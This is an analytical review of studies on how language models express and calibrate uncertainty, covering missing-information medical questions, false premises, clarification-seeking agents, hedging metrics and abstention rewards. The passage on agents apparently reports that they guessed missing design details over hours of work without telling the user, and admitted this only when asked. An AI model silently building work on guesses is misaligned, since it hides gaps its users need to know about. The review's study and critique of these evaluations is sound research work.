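The model in the introduction answered "false" to the statement that the Sahara is the world's largest desert. One unknown was whether "desert" includes polar desert. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability that it does, and its confidence in "false" would be 99% if polar desert counts and 5% if it doesn't. The formula gives an overall confidence of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 90%. The model had lowered its confidence to 70% after listing its unknowns.

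None of these experiments tested this approach, and it suits only gaps with a few possible values. It would be hard to apply to "I don't know much about deserts".

Another option is to treat the list as a second measurement, as Byun and colleagues did with their image score. A separate judge could rate how serious the listed gaps are, without seeing the model's confidence, and a formula fitted to graded answers could combine the rating with that confidence. The rating's fitted weight, $b$, would show whether the list is useful. If the judge rates the gaps no more serious for wrong answers than for right ones, $b$ should be close to zero.

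## Models given questions with information missing

A list of unknowns can help only if the gaps it lists are real. Researchers can't check this with ordinary trivia questions, because they don't know which facts a model lacks. They can instead create a gap by deleting information from a question or asking about something that doesn't exist, then check whether the model detects the gap.

### Removing the right answer

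Besides adding warnings to medical questions, *When Confidence Fails* includes a test in which something really was missing. It used 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers deleted the right option from each question, put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in a random position among the others, and scored that option as correct. This table compares the original questions with the altered ones. The last column is the share of all questions that a model got wrong with more than 80% confidence:

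| Model | Correct (%) | Average confidence (%) | Wrong with high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 → 19.2 | 80.9 → 69.1 | 3.4 → 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 38.2 | 90.9 → 86.3 | 18.0 → 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 → 36.8 | 90.1 → 87.1 | 24.8 → 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0 → 15.6 | 90.8 → 97.0 | 22.2 → 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 → 23.8 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 49.8 → 76.0 |

When the right answer was removed from the options, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 81% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 was the only model whose confidence fell by more than five points, and it was more than 80% confident in only 23% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Llama and Mistral became more confident.

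Part of GPT-5's fall may be misleading. Its average confidence was 49.9 points above its accuracy, but its ECE was 60.0 points. ECE can be larger than the average gap only if the model was underconfident in some bins. The only correct choice was "insufficient information", so GPT-5 must sometimes have chosen it with low confidence, perhaps to indicate that it was unsure of the diagnosis. These low ratings reduce the average even though they don't reflect doubt about a wrong answer.

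The label on the correct option was also odd, because the question still included all the clinical facts. A doctor who worked out the answer would conclude that the list of options was faulty, not that the information was insufficient.

In the other half of the study, the questions were complete, but models were warned that information might be missing. The strongest warning, that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis", lowered average confidence by only 1 to 4 points. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a small response was appropriate because nothing was missing. GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell slightly more after the warning (4.1 points) than after the deletion (3.0 points), so it reacted at least as much to being told that information might be missing as to the actual removal of information.

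Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran a similar test on newer models, with a better way to decline. They deleted the right option from half of 990 medical exam questions and left the other half intact. Models could leave the answer blank if no option was appropriate. A second prompt added that they must do so unless "highly confident that one of the options is clearly correct". These are the percentages of altered questions, from an American exam, on which each model still chose an option:

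| Model | Plain prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 |

Results on questions from African medical schools were almost the same. Grok 3 improved most, but it also lost accuracy on the intact questions. For the other four models, the safety prompt cut the share of altered questions they answered by about 18 points and their accuracy on the intact ones by only 1 point.

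The hedging was far from uniform. The prompt set a confidence threshold, which can separate altered questions from intact ones only if the models are already less confident on the altered ones. The models therefore had some useful doubt that the plain prompt didn't bring out. Handler and colleagues collected a numerical confidence with every answer but reported no calibration results, which could have shown how much useful doubt there was.

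Deleting an option is different from leaving out a fact. Handler and colleagues also used 181 health questions that physicians had judged to need more context and that contained no signs of danger. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 73% of them without asking for more information, and DeepSeek R1 answered 96%. In one example, a patient described recurring hand tremors with little context, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

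The models did much better on 180 incomplete questions that might be urgent, failing on 5% to 36% of them. Handler and colleagues infer that models are more sensitive to signs of danger than to missing context. But the two sets were graded by different standards, and a model could pass on an urgent question by recommending emergency care without identifying any missing information.

### An organ that doesn't exist

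To separate medical reasoning from memorised knowledge, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented the glianorex, the organ in one of Hills's examples, and generated textbooks and exam questions about it. The questions later became part of MetaMedQA, a test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. According to *Medmarks* (2026), MetaMedQA has 1,373 multiple-choice questions with two added options, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

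"I don't know" is the correct choice for 162 of the questions, including 100 about the fictional organ. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-4o chose it for 3.7% of those 162 with a plain prompt, and for 44.4% to 51.8% with prompts warning that some questions might be unanswerable.

Newer models still often answer questions that have information missing. In *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones, or 4.3% with reasoning turned off. Neither prompt mentioned unanswerable questions.

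These figures somewhat understate how often models detect problems in the questions. Jev, the other model in that comparison, gave a medical answer to 52 of the 100 questions about the fictional organ, "None of the above" to 38 and "I don't know" to 10. "None of the above" is a sensible reply to these questions, but the scoring counts it as a failure.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used a prompt closer to "consider the unknowns". For every MetaMedQA question, the model had to give an answer, a numerical confidence and a judgement of whether it needed more information. GPT-5.5 recognised 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-4.1 nano recognised 25.9%. GPT-4.1 nano is a small model that got only 56.4% of the whole test right, but it recognised three times as many unanswerable questions as GPT-6 Sol did with a plain prompt, most likely because the prompts differed.

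Asking about missing information may therefore help models notice it. But nobody ran the same models without the extra judgement, and a prompt can also raise this score by making a model choose "I don't know" more often on every question. GPT-5.5 was still overconfident by about six points, with an AUROC of 0.819. GPT-4.1 nano was overconfident by 23 points, with an AUROC of 0.582. It had a much higher AUROC, 0.873, on the 108 diagnostic cases in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), but it got six of those wrong, too few for a reliable comparison.

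### False premises

Questions can also contain a false assumption, and the model then has to detect that nothing supports it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half the questions contained a false assumption.

The models' token probabilities barely distinguished sound questions from those with false premises, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.58. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43, worse than chance, for the fifth. Qwen2.5-7B's average rating was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises, so it rated nearly all of them as sound.

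Wagner then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, and a variant reached 0.78. A classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.59, so word choice can't explain all of the probe's success. The models' internal states contained information about false premises that was mostly missing from their replies.

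A further test shows what happens when a prompt pushes models to look for such faults. Wagner told two of the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering, using 120 questions of each kind. In another condition, the model received this instruction only when the probe flagged a question. Each cell gives the percentage of false premises the model challenged, then the percentage of sound questions it challenged:

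| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Point out false assumptions | 74 / 57 | 76 / 78 |
| Point them out when the probe flags the question | 42 / 14 | 41 / 16 |

Under the general instruction, Llama invented objections, such as "it is not mandatory to have headlights on during the day". If a challenge is treated as a yes-or-no rating, the AUROC is 0.585 for Llama and 0.49 for Qwen. Qwen's score is about what chance would give, which suggests its challenges were only hedging.

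The probe helped, with 75% of Llama's challenges aimed at premises that were actually false, compared with 56% under the general instruction. This is a smaller gain than the paper's abstract suggests, where Wagner describes the probe as tripling the precision of the challenges. Many of the challenges were also wrong about what the mistake was.

A model that rarely objects can be better at telling flawed questions from ordinary ones than a model that objects to everything. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small on-device model on 110 questions with false premises. The model declined or corrected 31% of them and made up answers to the rest. But it refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a model that objects to everything. The other small models in the comparison made up far fewer answers.

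### Gaps with something to fill them

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows that a model may mention a gap in one version of a question and ignore the same gap in another. In one school maths problem, Jones has 14 items and the text gives no price. Two versions of the question each add a claim that the original problem doesn't support. When the question says that Jones was born in Ohio and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that the problem contains no financial information. When the question says that Jones sells each item for $3, the model calculates $42.

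Madiraju tested four models on 150 problems in each condition. The models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that a problem lacked necessary information when a detail added to it gave them a number to use. When the added detail concerned a person in the problem, the largest model, Gemma-4-26B, pointed this out in 91% of cases if the detail was useless and 79% if it was usable.

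As Madiraju acknowledges, calculating $42 is reasonable when someone has just supplied a price. The prompt also didn't tell the models to rely only on the original problem. The result matters more when the price comes from a faulty document or another AI agent. It also suggests that a model's list of unknowns may leave out assumptions it has already adopted, even though an unsupported assumption is one of the best reasons to doubt an answer.

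Madiraju tried and failed to fix the problem by requiring the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one model, but it shows that asking a model to check a question can make both its answers and its checking worse.

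### Noticing a gap without mentioning it

In other tests, models also recognise more gaps than they report. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models judge ambiguous questions with how they answer them. Models often recognised the ambiguity when asked about it, but almost always answered directly when given only the question. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

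*It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a short lesson on prompting, gives figures for the ten models that Su and Cardie tested. The models often recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked, but none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. The first figure covers only ambiguous questions, so a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100%. The gap between judgement and behaviour therefore partly reflects how readily models say "ambiguous".

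AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including unanswerable ones. A carefully written system prompt made models decline to answer more often, but the researchers did not think it fixed the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. Extra training in reasoning reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average.

Failing to mention missing information can do more harm when a model works as an agent, because it may build hours of work on a guess. The lesson's editor, Luke Topfer, describes agents that repeatedly misunderstood a design over four attempts, each lasting several hours. When Topfer asked, the agent replied that it had known which details were missing and had guessed them. Topfer doesn't put much weight on that admission, and a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what it had noticed at the time.

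### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A low confidence score doesn't tell an agent whether to work more carefully or ask the user a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* replaces the single score with two. At each step, the agent:

1. reasons about the situation.
2. rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing), and explains the rating.
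3. asks for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher, and otherwise chooses an action.
4. states its confidence in the action and explains it.

The simplest alternative in the study also asks the agent what information might be missing, but only after it has chosen an action. The comparison therefore partly tests the effect of asking before the decision instead of after, though the new method also adds a scale and a rule for acting on it.

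In the paper, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments to create known gaps. A household task might become "put a mug somewhere", and a shopping task might omit the product's colour and material. If the agent asked for clarification, it received the full request.

The published precision, recall and accuracy make it possible to work out how often agents asked. Each cell gives the percentage of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked for clarification, then the percentage of complete ones:

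| Model | Household, one score | Household, two scores | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26 / 15 | 48 / 3 | 9 / 28 | 11 / 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 / 39 | 93 / 66 | 10 / 62 | 70 / 58 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 / 0 | 61 / 23 | 30 / 19 | 83 / 39 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30 / 14 | 74 / 49 | 6 / 57 | 51 / 51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 / 17 | 73 / 30 | 15 / 79 | 26 / 84 |

On household tasks, the two-score method helped four of the five models tell incomplete requests from complete ones. GPT-5.1 asked more often when a detail was missing and less often when none was. DeepSeek got worse because it asked about many more of the complete requests.

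In the shopping task, four of the five models asked for clarification more often on complete requests than on incomplete ones when a single score was used. Complete requests have more requirements and are harder to satisfy, so the models may have asked when they couldn't find a matching product. Separate scores should keep models from mistaking a difficult request for an incomplete one. They largely did so for DeepSeek and GLM-4.7, but GPT-OSS-120B still asked on 84% of the complete requests.

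Matsnev's main measure, F1, hides this problem. F1 combines precision (the share of requests for clarification that were needed) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked). An agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

The two-score method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping, well above the one-score method's 0.39 and 0.18. But always asking would have matched the two-score method on household tasks and easily beaten it on shopping.

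The agents were still overconfident with the extra question, and GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across methods and environments. Average success across all models and environments also fell slightly when prompts asked for more about uncertainty, from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this drop to reasoning used on the request instead of the task. With at most 2,500 tasks per method, a 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

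### Scoring a list against a known gap

None of these experiments checks whether a model's written list of unknowns includes the information the researchers left out. Two measures would do that, and both need a complete and an incomplete version of every question.

Researchers can test whether a model's list names the missing fact by removing, for example, the price from a maths problem and checking how often the model lists the price as missing. A long or vague list will sometimes include the missing fact by luck, so they also check how often the model lists the price as missing even when the problem states it. Suppose one model lists the price for 80% of incomplete problems and 5% of complete ones, while another lists it for 90% and 85%. The second model scores higher on incomplete problems, but its lists are of little use for telling whether the price is missing.

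The instruction must also allow an empty list. The sample prompt in *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* does this by asking the model to say so plainly if nothing is missing.

Whoever scores the lists should also know which fact the researcher removed. When Madiraju asked models to judge worked solutions, they passed 78% to 99% of those with a step deleted. Passing such a solution isn't always a mistake, because a reader can often fill in the missing step, but the result suggests that a model may miss the gap without help.

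The other measure is whether confidence falls more when a fact is missing than when none is. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting the Unknown*, prove within a theoretical model that uncertainty about a response should fall as a prompt becomes more informative. Removing a relevant fact should therefore lower confidence on average. The test is whether the list makes that fall larger. If $c$ is average confidence, the effect of the list is

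$$\left(c^{\text{list}}_{\text{complete}} - c^{\text{list}}_{\text{incomplete}}\right) - \left(c^{\text{plain}}_{\text{complete}} - c^{\text{plain}}_{\text{incomplete}}\right).$$

An invented example shows how this separates hedging from a useful response:

| | Complete questions | Incomplete questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| List, with hedging | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
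| List, with gaps noticed | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

Confidence falls by 23 points when the model notices the missing information, but doesn't fall when the model only hedges. Confidence should fall by about as much as accuracy does, so a bigger fall isn't always better. If accuracy on the incomplete questions is still 80%, 60% confidence is too low.

The prompt also has to make clear what the confidence refers to. Ambiguity about this may have been a problem with GPT-5 on the altered medical questions. The researcher could ask the model for a best guess on every question, record separately whether it thinks the question is answerable, and measure calibration using only its confidence in the guess.

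A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it lists the missing price but its confidence stays at 85%, it has the problem that Soll and colleagues describe in people, who know that they lack knowledge but don't know what to do about it. If its confidence falls only on incomplete problems but it never lists the price, it has detected the gap in some other way, and the list may not be what lowered its confidence.

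## Whether a model's expressions of doubt track its uncertainty

Most chatbot users never see a model's confidence as a percentage. They see "probably", "I think", or no qualification at all, and if listing unknowns made the model more doubtful, they would usually see that doubt expressed in the same way. Such words are useful only if they track the model's uncertainty, and a prompt can also make a model use them merely as a matter of style.

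### Matching words to repeated answers

*MetaFaith* compares two numbers for each claim in a model's answer. The first is decisiveness, which is how assertive the wording is on a scale from 0 to 1, as rated by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, Gemini rates "almost certain" 0.93, "probably" 0.68 and "unlikely" 0.20, close to the median probabilities that people attach to those phrases (0.95, 0.70 and 0.20).

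The second is the model's own confidence in the claim, which the researchers estimate from how many of 20 repeated answers agree with it. If 14 agree and 6 contradict the claim, confidence is 0.7. For an answer with $N$ claims, where claim $n$ has decisiveness $d_n$ and confidence $c_n$, the faithfulness score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert d_n - c_n\rvert.$$

The score for a whole test combines the average $F$ at each level of confidence, giving every level the same weight. A model that is usually sure therefore can't get a high score just by always sounding sure.

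This formula does not take into account whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose a model gives the birth years of 100 obscure painters. For each painter, it says he was "probably" born in a certain year, and 14 of its 20 repeated answers agree with that year. Its faithfulness is 1 − |0.68 − 0.70| = 0.98, which is almost perfect. If only 40 of the years are right, the model is still badly calibrated, and a reader who takes "probably" to mean 70% will be overconfident by 30 points.

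Calibration and faithfulness can also conflict. A model that does not detect a gap in its knowledge may give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. If listing unknowns led it to use "possibly" instead of "certainly", its calibration would improve but its faithfulness would fall. In the *MetaFaith* data, faithfulness correlated only weakly with ECE and the Brier score, with coefficients below 0.25 in absolute value in most settings.

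### What the metacognitive prompts changed

The researchers tested 19 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models hardly hedged. GPT-5 had an average faithfulness of 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.48, while a model that never hedged would score about 0.5. Simple requests to express doubt, with the best one chosen for each test, raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.61.

To improve on that, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer system prompts that drew on metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. Some instructed the model to reflect on its certainty in intermediate "meta-thoughts". Others described it as an agent highly sensitive to its own certainty. The most successful kind added examples of hedging phrases. These prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a simple request. Human judges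 preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. The simple request also raised the share of questions that models declined from 1% to about 7%, compared with about 2% under the metacognitive prompts.

However, the score rewards hedging. A model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its confidence, would get

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1 - \lvert 0.5 - c\rvert\bigr)\,dc = 0.75.$$

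That is better than GPT-5 did with the best simple requests. The largest reported improvements are 0.30 and 61%. If both come from the same model, its score rose from about 0.49 to 0.79, barely above what uniform hedging would achieve. So a rise in faithfulness doesn't show that the model expressed doubt about the right claims. The 83% doesn't show this either, because people can prefer a cautious answer without being any better at spotting wrong answers.

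The prompts barely changed the models' confidence as measured by repeated answers. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence averaged 0.49 with no instruction, 0.43 with the simple request and 0.45 with the metacognitive prompts. The researchers conclude that the gains came from changes in how the models worded their answers. An instruction to "consider the unknowns" would have to change more than wording to improve the models' underlying calibration.

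### Listing known facts first

An older technique, Fact-and-Reflection, is almost the reverse of listing unknowns. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-3 for the facts it needed to answer a question, then their sources, then its reasoning, and finally its answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 30.3 points with a plain prompt and 22.8 with Fact-and-Reflection. The paper reports a 23.5% reduction, but these averages give 24.8%.

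The figures come from token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues left out stated confidence because it had done worst in a first comparison. They did report a second measure, which adds the average shortfall from 100% confidence on right answers to the average confidence on wrong ones. (The paper calls it an average of the two, but one published value is 106.3, which only a sum could reach.) If $\bar p_R$ is average confidence on right answers and $\bar p_W$ on wrong ones, the measure is

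$$(1 - \bar p_R) + \bar p_W = 1 - (\bar p_R - \bar p_W),$$

and a constant shift in confidence cancels out. It fell from 54.6 to 47.0, so the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened from 45 points to 53. Fact-and-Reflection therefore did more than lower every answer equally.

That result looks fragile, though. Only the last of the five versions tested beat the plain prompt on this measure. Leaving out the question about sources brought the score to 60.5, and it's hard to see why asking an old model for sources it may have invented should matter so much. A different method in the same study, which simply told the model to generate some knowledge about the question, worsened ECE to 33.0.

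The technique also raised the share of answers that expressed a concern, such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence", to 8.8%, from 3.9% with a step-by-step prompt. With the technique, 25% of the answers that expressed a concern were right, compared with 67% of the others. These figures imply that concerns appeared in about 18% of wrong answers and 3.5% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. The AUROC was 0.51 with the step-by-step prompt, so concerns in those answers barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

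Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the right answer. One reply, that the question was "not possible to answer with current evidence", could never match "True", so raising the concern would itself have caused the answer to be marked wrong. The concerns still helped in deciding what to look up. Adding outside information raised accuracy by 68% on the questions that had prompted concerns, compared with 15% on questions picked at random, though the first group had more room to improve.

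Later results give reason to doubt that the technique makes a model's wording match its uncertainty. When *MetaFaith* applied it to four newer models on four tests, faithfulness fell in all 16 cases, from 0.39–0.62 to 0.17–0.28. The researchers think the request to reflect made the models explain themselves more and sound surer. But they also switched to a different estimate of confidence when testing the technique, the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. Scores as low as 0.2 suggest that this estimate was low for almost every answer, so the fall exaggerates the harm.

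### Taking the doubt out of a model's reasoning

A reasoning model often writes words like "maybe" and "wait" before it answers. It also does what those words suggest, such as considering another answer and rejecting it. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the words from the reasoning steps they suggest.

They first compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published figures for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical to three decimals on every test, so one model's figures seem to have been copied from the other's by mistake, which makes six of the comparisons doubtful. The pattern is still strong, and more accurate answers don't explain it. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less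 accurate than the ordinary one (57% against 64%) but had a better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues then took the reasoning that one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had written and had GPT-4.1 edit out one ingredient at a time. The model read the edited reasoning and gave its answer and confidence again. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, except when they removed the reasoning altogether, which cost about three. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

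| Reasoning | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| Without the model's assessment of its confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without words of doubt | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Without exploring and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Removing the words of doubt made the model overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The words seem to have lowered confidence in general and blurred the differences between answers, which is close to hedging. Removing the model's exploration of alternatives made both measures worse, so those alternatives carried information about which answers were wrong.

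Yoon and colleagues explain the higher AUROC by noting that the model now used almost only two confidence levels, 65% and 95%, on TriviaQA. That can't be the whole reason, because fewer levels create ties, which normally lower AUROC. The two levels must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the finer scale did. GPT-4.1, which knows many of the answers, may have edited right and wrong reasoning slightly differently. The cut that removed exploration also kept only the parts that supported the final answer, so the remaining reasoning was both shorter and one-sided.

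The row on self-assessment is the most relevant to "consider the unknowns". The researchers had added a passage to the end of this model's reasoning in which the model reviewed its thinking and judged how sure to be. Removing that passage lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.03, so most of the useful doubt had come from thinking about the question. A list of unknowns might do better than this review if it makes the model think about the question again, for instance to work out what a CX-5 is.

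Ordinary models can learn the habit from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues gave three such models a prompt containing three examples of a reasoning model's thinking. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but its ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784. GLM-4 improved even more. Its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. This is some of the best evidence that a prompt can improve discrimination as well as calibration, though a comparison with examples of equally long but straightforward reasoning would make it stronger. Making reasoning models think longer by adding "Wait," at the end did not reliably improve calibration.

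### Phrases that go with high confidence

If particular words changed a model's confidence by themselves, a developer could ban them. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in the reasoning of nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, using a regression to predict a model's confidence from the phrases in its reasoning (*Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*).

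Surprisingly, phrases containing "hmm" and "wait" were associated with higher confidence in one model, as was "option perhaps answer", although "perhaps" alone was associated with lower confidence. The same phrase was often associated with higher confidence in one model and lower confidence in another. Other phrases, such as "pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream", probably just identify the kind of question, and a model may be less sure about geometry whatever words it uses.

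Ozaki and colleagues tested for cause and effect by telling each model to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, and separately by telling it to use them. If the phrases caused overconfidence, avoiding them should reduce ECE and using them should raise it. Here are five of the nine models, with ECE first and then accuracy:

| Model | No instruction | Avoid the phrases | Use the phrases |
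|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 62.7% | 0.318 / 63.0% | 0.312 / 61.6% |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 / 62.0% | 0.079 / 25.1% | 0.267 / 48.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 / 75.9% | 0.166 / 82.6% | 0.167 / 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 / 27.4% | 0.205 / 50.1% | 0.245 / 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 66.0% | 0.128 / 65.4% | 0.132 / 24.5% |

Avoiding the phrases reduced ECE in seven of the nine models, and the paper concludes that the phrases affect confidence. But using them also reduced ECE in five models, including four in this table. For R1 Qwen and Qwen3, the opposite instructions had nearly the same effect. R1 Llama had a low ECE of 0.079, but its accuracy was about what guessing would produce. The instructions evidently disturbed the models' reasoning in ways that had little to do with the phrases themselves.

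Phi-4 mini's results are the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion. When it avoided the phrases, its accuracy hardly changed and its AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711, but its Brier score got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the other two results. The researchers also measured confidence from the probability of the answer's letter after the reasoning, a method Michael and colleagues warned about. GPT-oss had an average confidence of about 97% by this method and an AUROC of 0.532, so there was little real variation in its confidence for any phrase to explain.

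### Answers that come before the reasoning

Words of doubt can't affect an answer that the model has already settled on. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for answers settled early by cutting off a model's reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asking for an answer each time. The reasoning is probably contributing if these answers match the final one increasingly often as it goes on, and probably isn't if they match from the start.

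They sorted responses by how strongly agreement rose during the reasoning (a rank correlation, with 0.4 as the dividing line) and had o3-mini count the flaws in each piece of reasoning. Responses with premature confidence averaged 0.47 flaws on common-sense questions, compared with 0.17 for the others, and 5.84 on law school logic, compared with 4.36. On graduate-level science and multi-step puzzles, the difference was only about 10%. Among correct answers to the common-sense questions, 12.5% of the premature responses still had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others (with the dividing line at 0.5).

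A low correlation can mean either that the model knew the answer at once or that its answers never settled down. The flaw counts may also be unreliable. The paper's main example is a question about which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might *not* like. The model reasons that he would probably favour a "control model", and it answers "manual". The paper calls this a contradiction, but if James would favour a control model, that is a good reason to choose a different answer.

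A model's confidence can change even after it has settled on an answer. Yoon and colleagues made similar cuts, but asked for a stated confidence each time. In their example, the model answered Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the reasoning, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again when the reasoning ruled him out. Across two sets of factual questions, accuracy changed little during the reasoning, but AUROC rose steadily for the reasoning models and showed no such improvement for the ordinary ones. A list of unknowns could therefore still be useful after a model has chosen its answer, if the model's confidence responds to the list.

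Gai and colleagues also trained models to let their confidence build gradually. On hard arithmetic puzzles, accuracy was 42 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, and flawed reasoning was much less common. Gai and colleagues did not test whether the models' stated confidence became better calibrated.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

The drawback of doubt is clearer when it makes a model withhold an answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that tested self-critique, tried to get models to withhold mainly their wrong answers. Their prompt asks for a confidence from 0 to 1 and describes an imaginary scoring system: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, including humility and "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

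An answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. This is more than the 0.4 points for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.7, so a model maximizing its expected score would answer only when it was more than 70% sure. If abstaining earned nothing, the threshold would be 50%.

Zong and colleagues added the reward and the principles one after the other, which makes it possible to separate their effects. These results are for GPT-5 mini on 14,267 trivia questions. The counts per 100 questions follow from the published answer rates and error rates:

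| Prompt | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Confidence, and points for right and wrong answers | 43.6 | 41.2 | 15.2 |
| The same, with +0.4 for "I don't know" | 40.1 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| The same, with the five principles | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 |

Adding the reward avoided 12.4 wrong answers and lost 3.5 right ones, or about 3.6 wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost. Adding the principles avoided another 8.8 wrong answers and lost another 3.7 right ones, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio for the whole change from the plain question to the full prompt was 3.2.

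Withholding answers at random would have avoided only about 0.9 wrong answers per right answer lost when the reward was added, and 0.7 when the principles were added. Both additions therefore did much better than random withholding. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how the user weighs wrong answers against lost right ones. Under the prompt's scoring, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" gains 1.4 points and replacing a right one loses 0.6, so avoiding more than 0.43 wrong answers per right answer lost raises the score. For someone who minds losing a right answer three times as much as getting a wrong one, the reward would still be worthwhile but the principles wouldn't.

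The ratio also depends on how hard the questions are. On SimpleQA Verified, where GPT-5 mini got 87% of the plain questions wrong, the full prompt avoided about seven wrong answers for each right one lost. Withholding answers at random would have done about as well, so a ratio twice as high as 3.2 doesn't mean the prompt worked better there.

GPT-5 mini didn't answer in the way that would maximise its points. Doubling the reward for "I don't know" to 0.8 should have raised the confidence it needed to answer from 70% to 90%, yet with the principles in place it answered slightly more questions (60.5%, up from 56.4%). When the reward was 40 points, the best policy was never to answer, but without the principles the model still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given. The reward seems mostly to signal that "I don't know" is acceptable.

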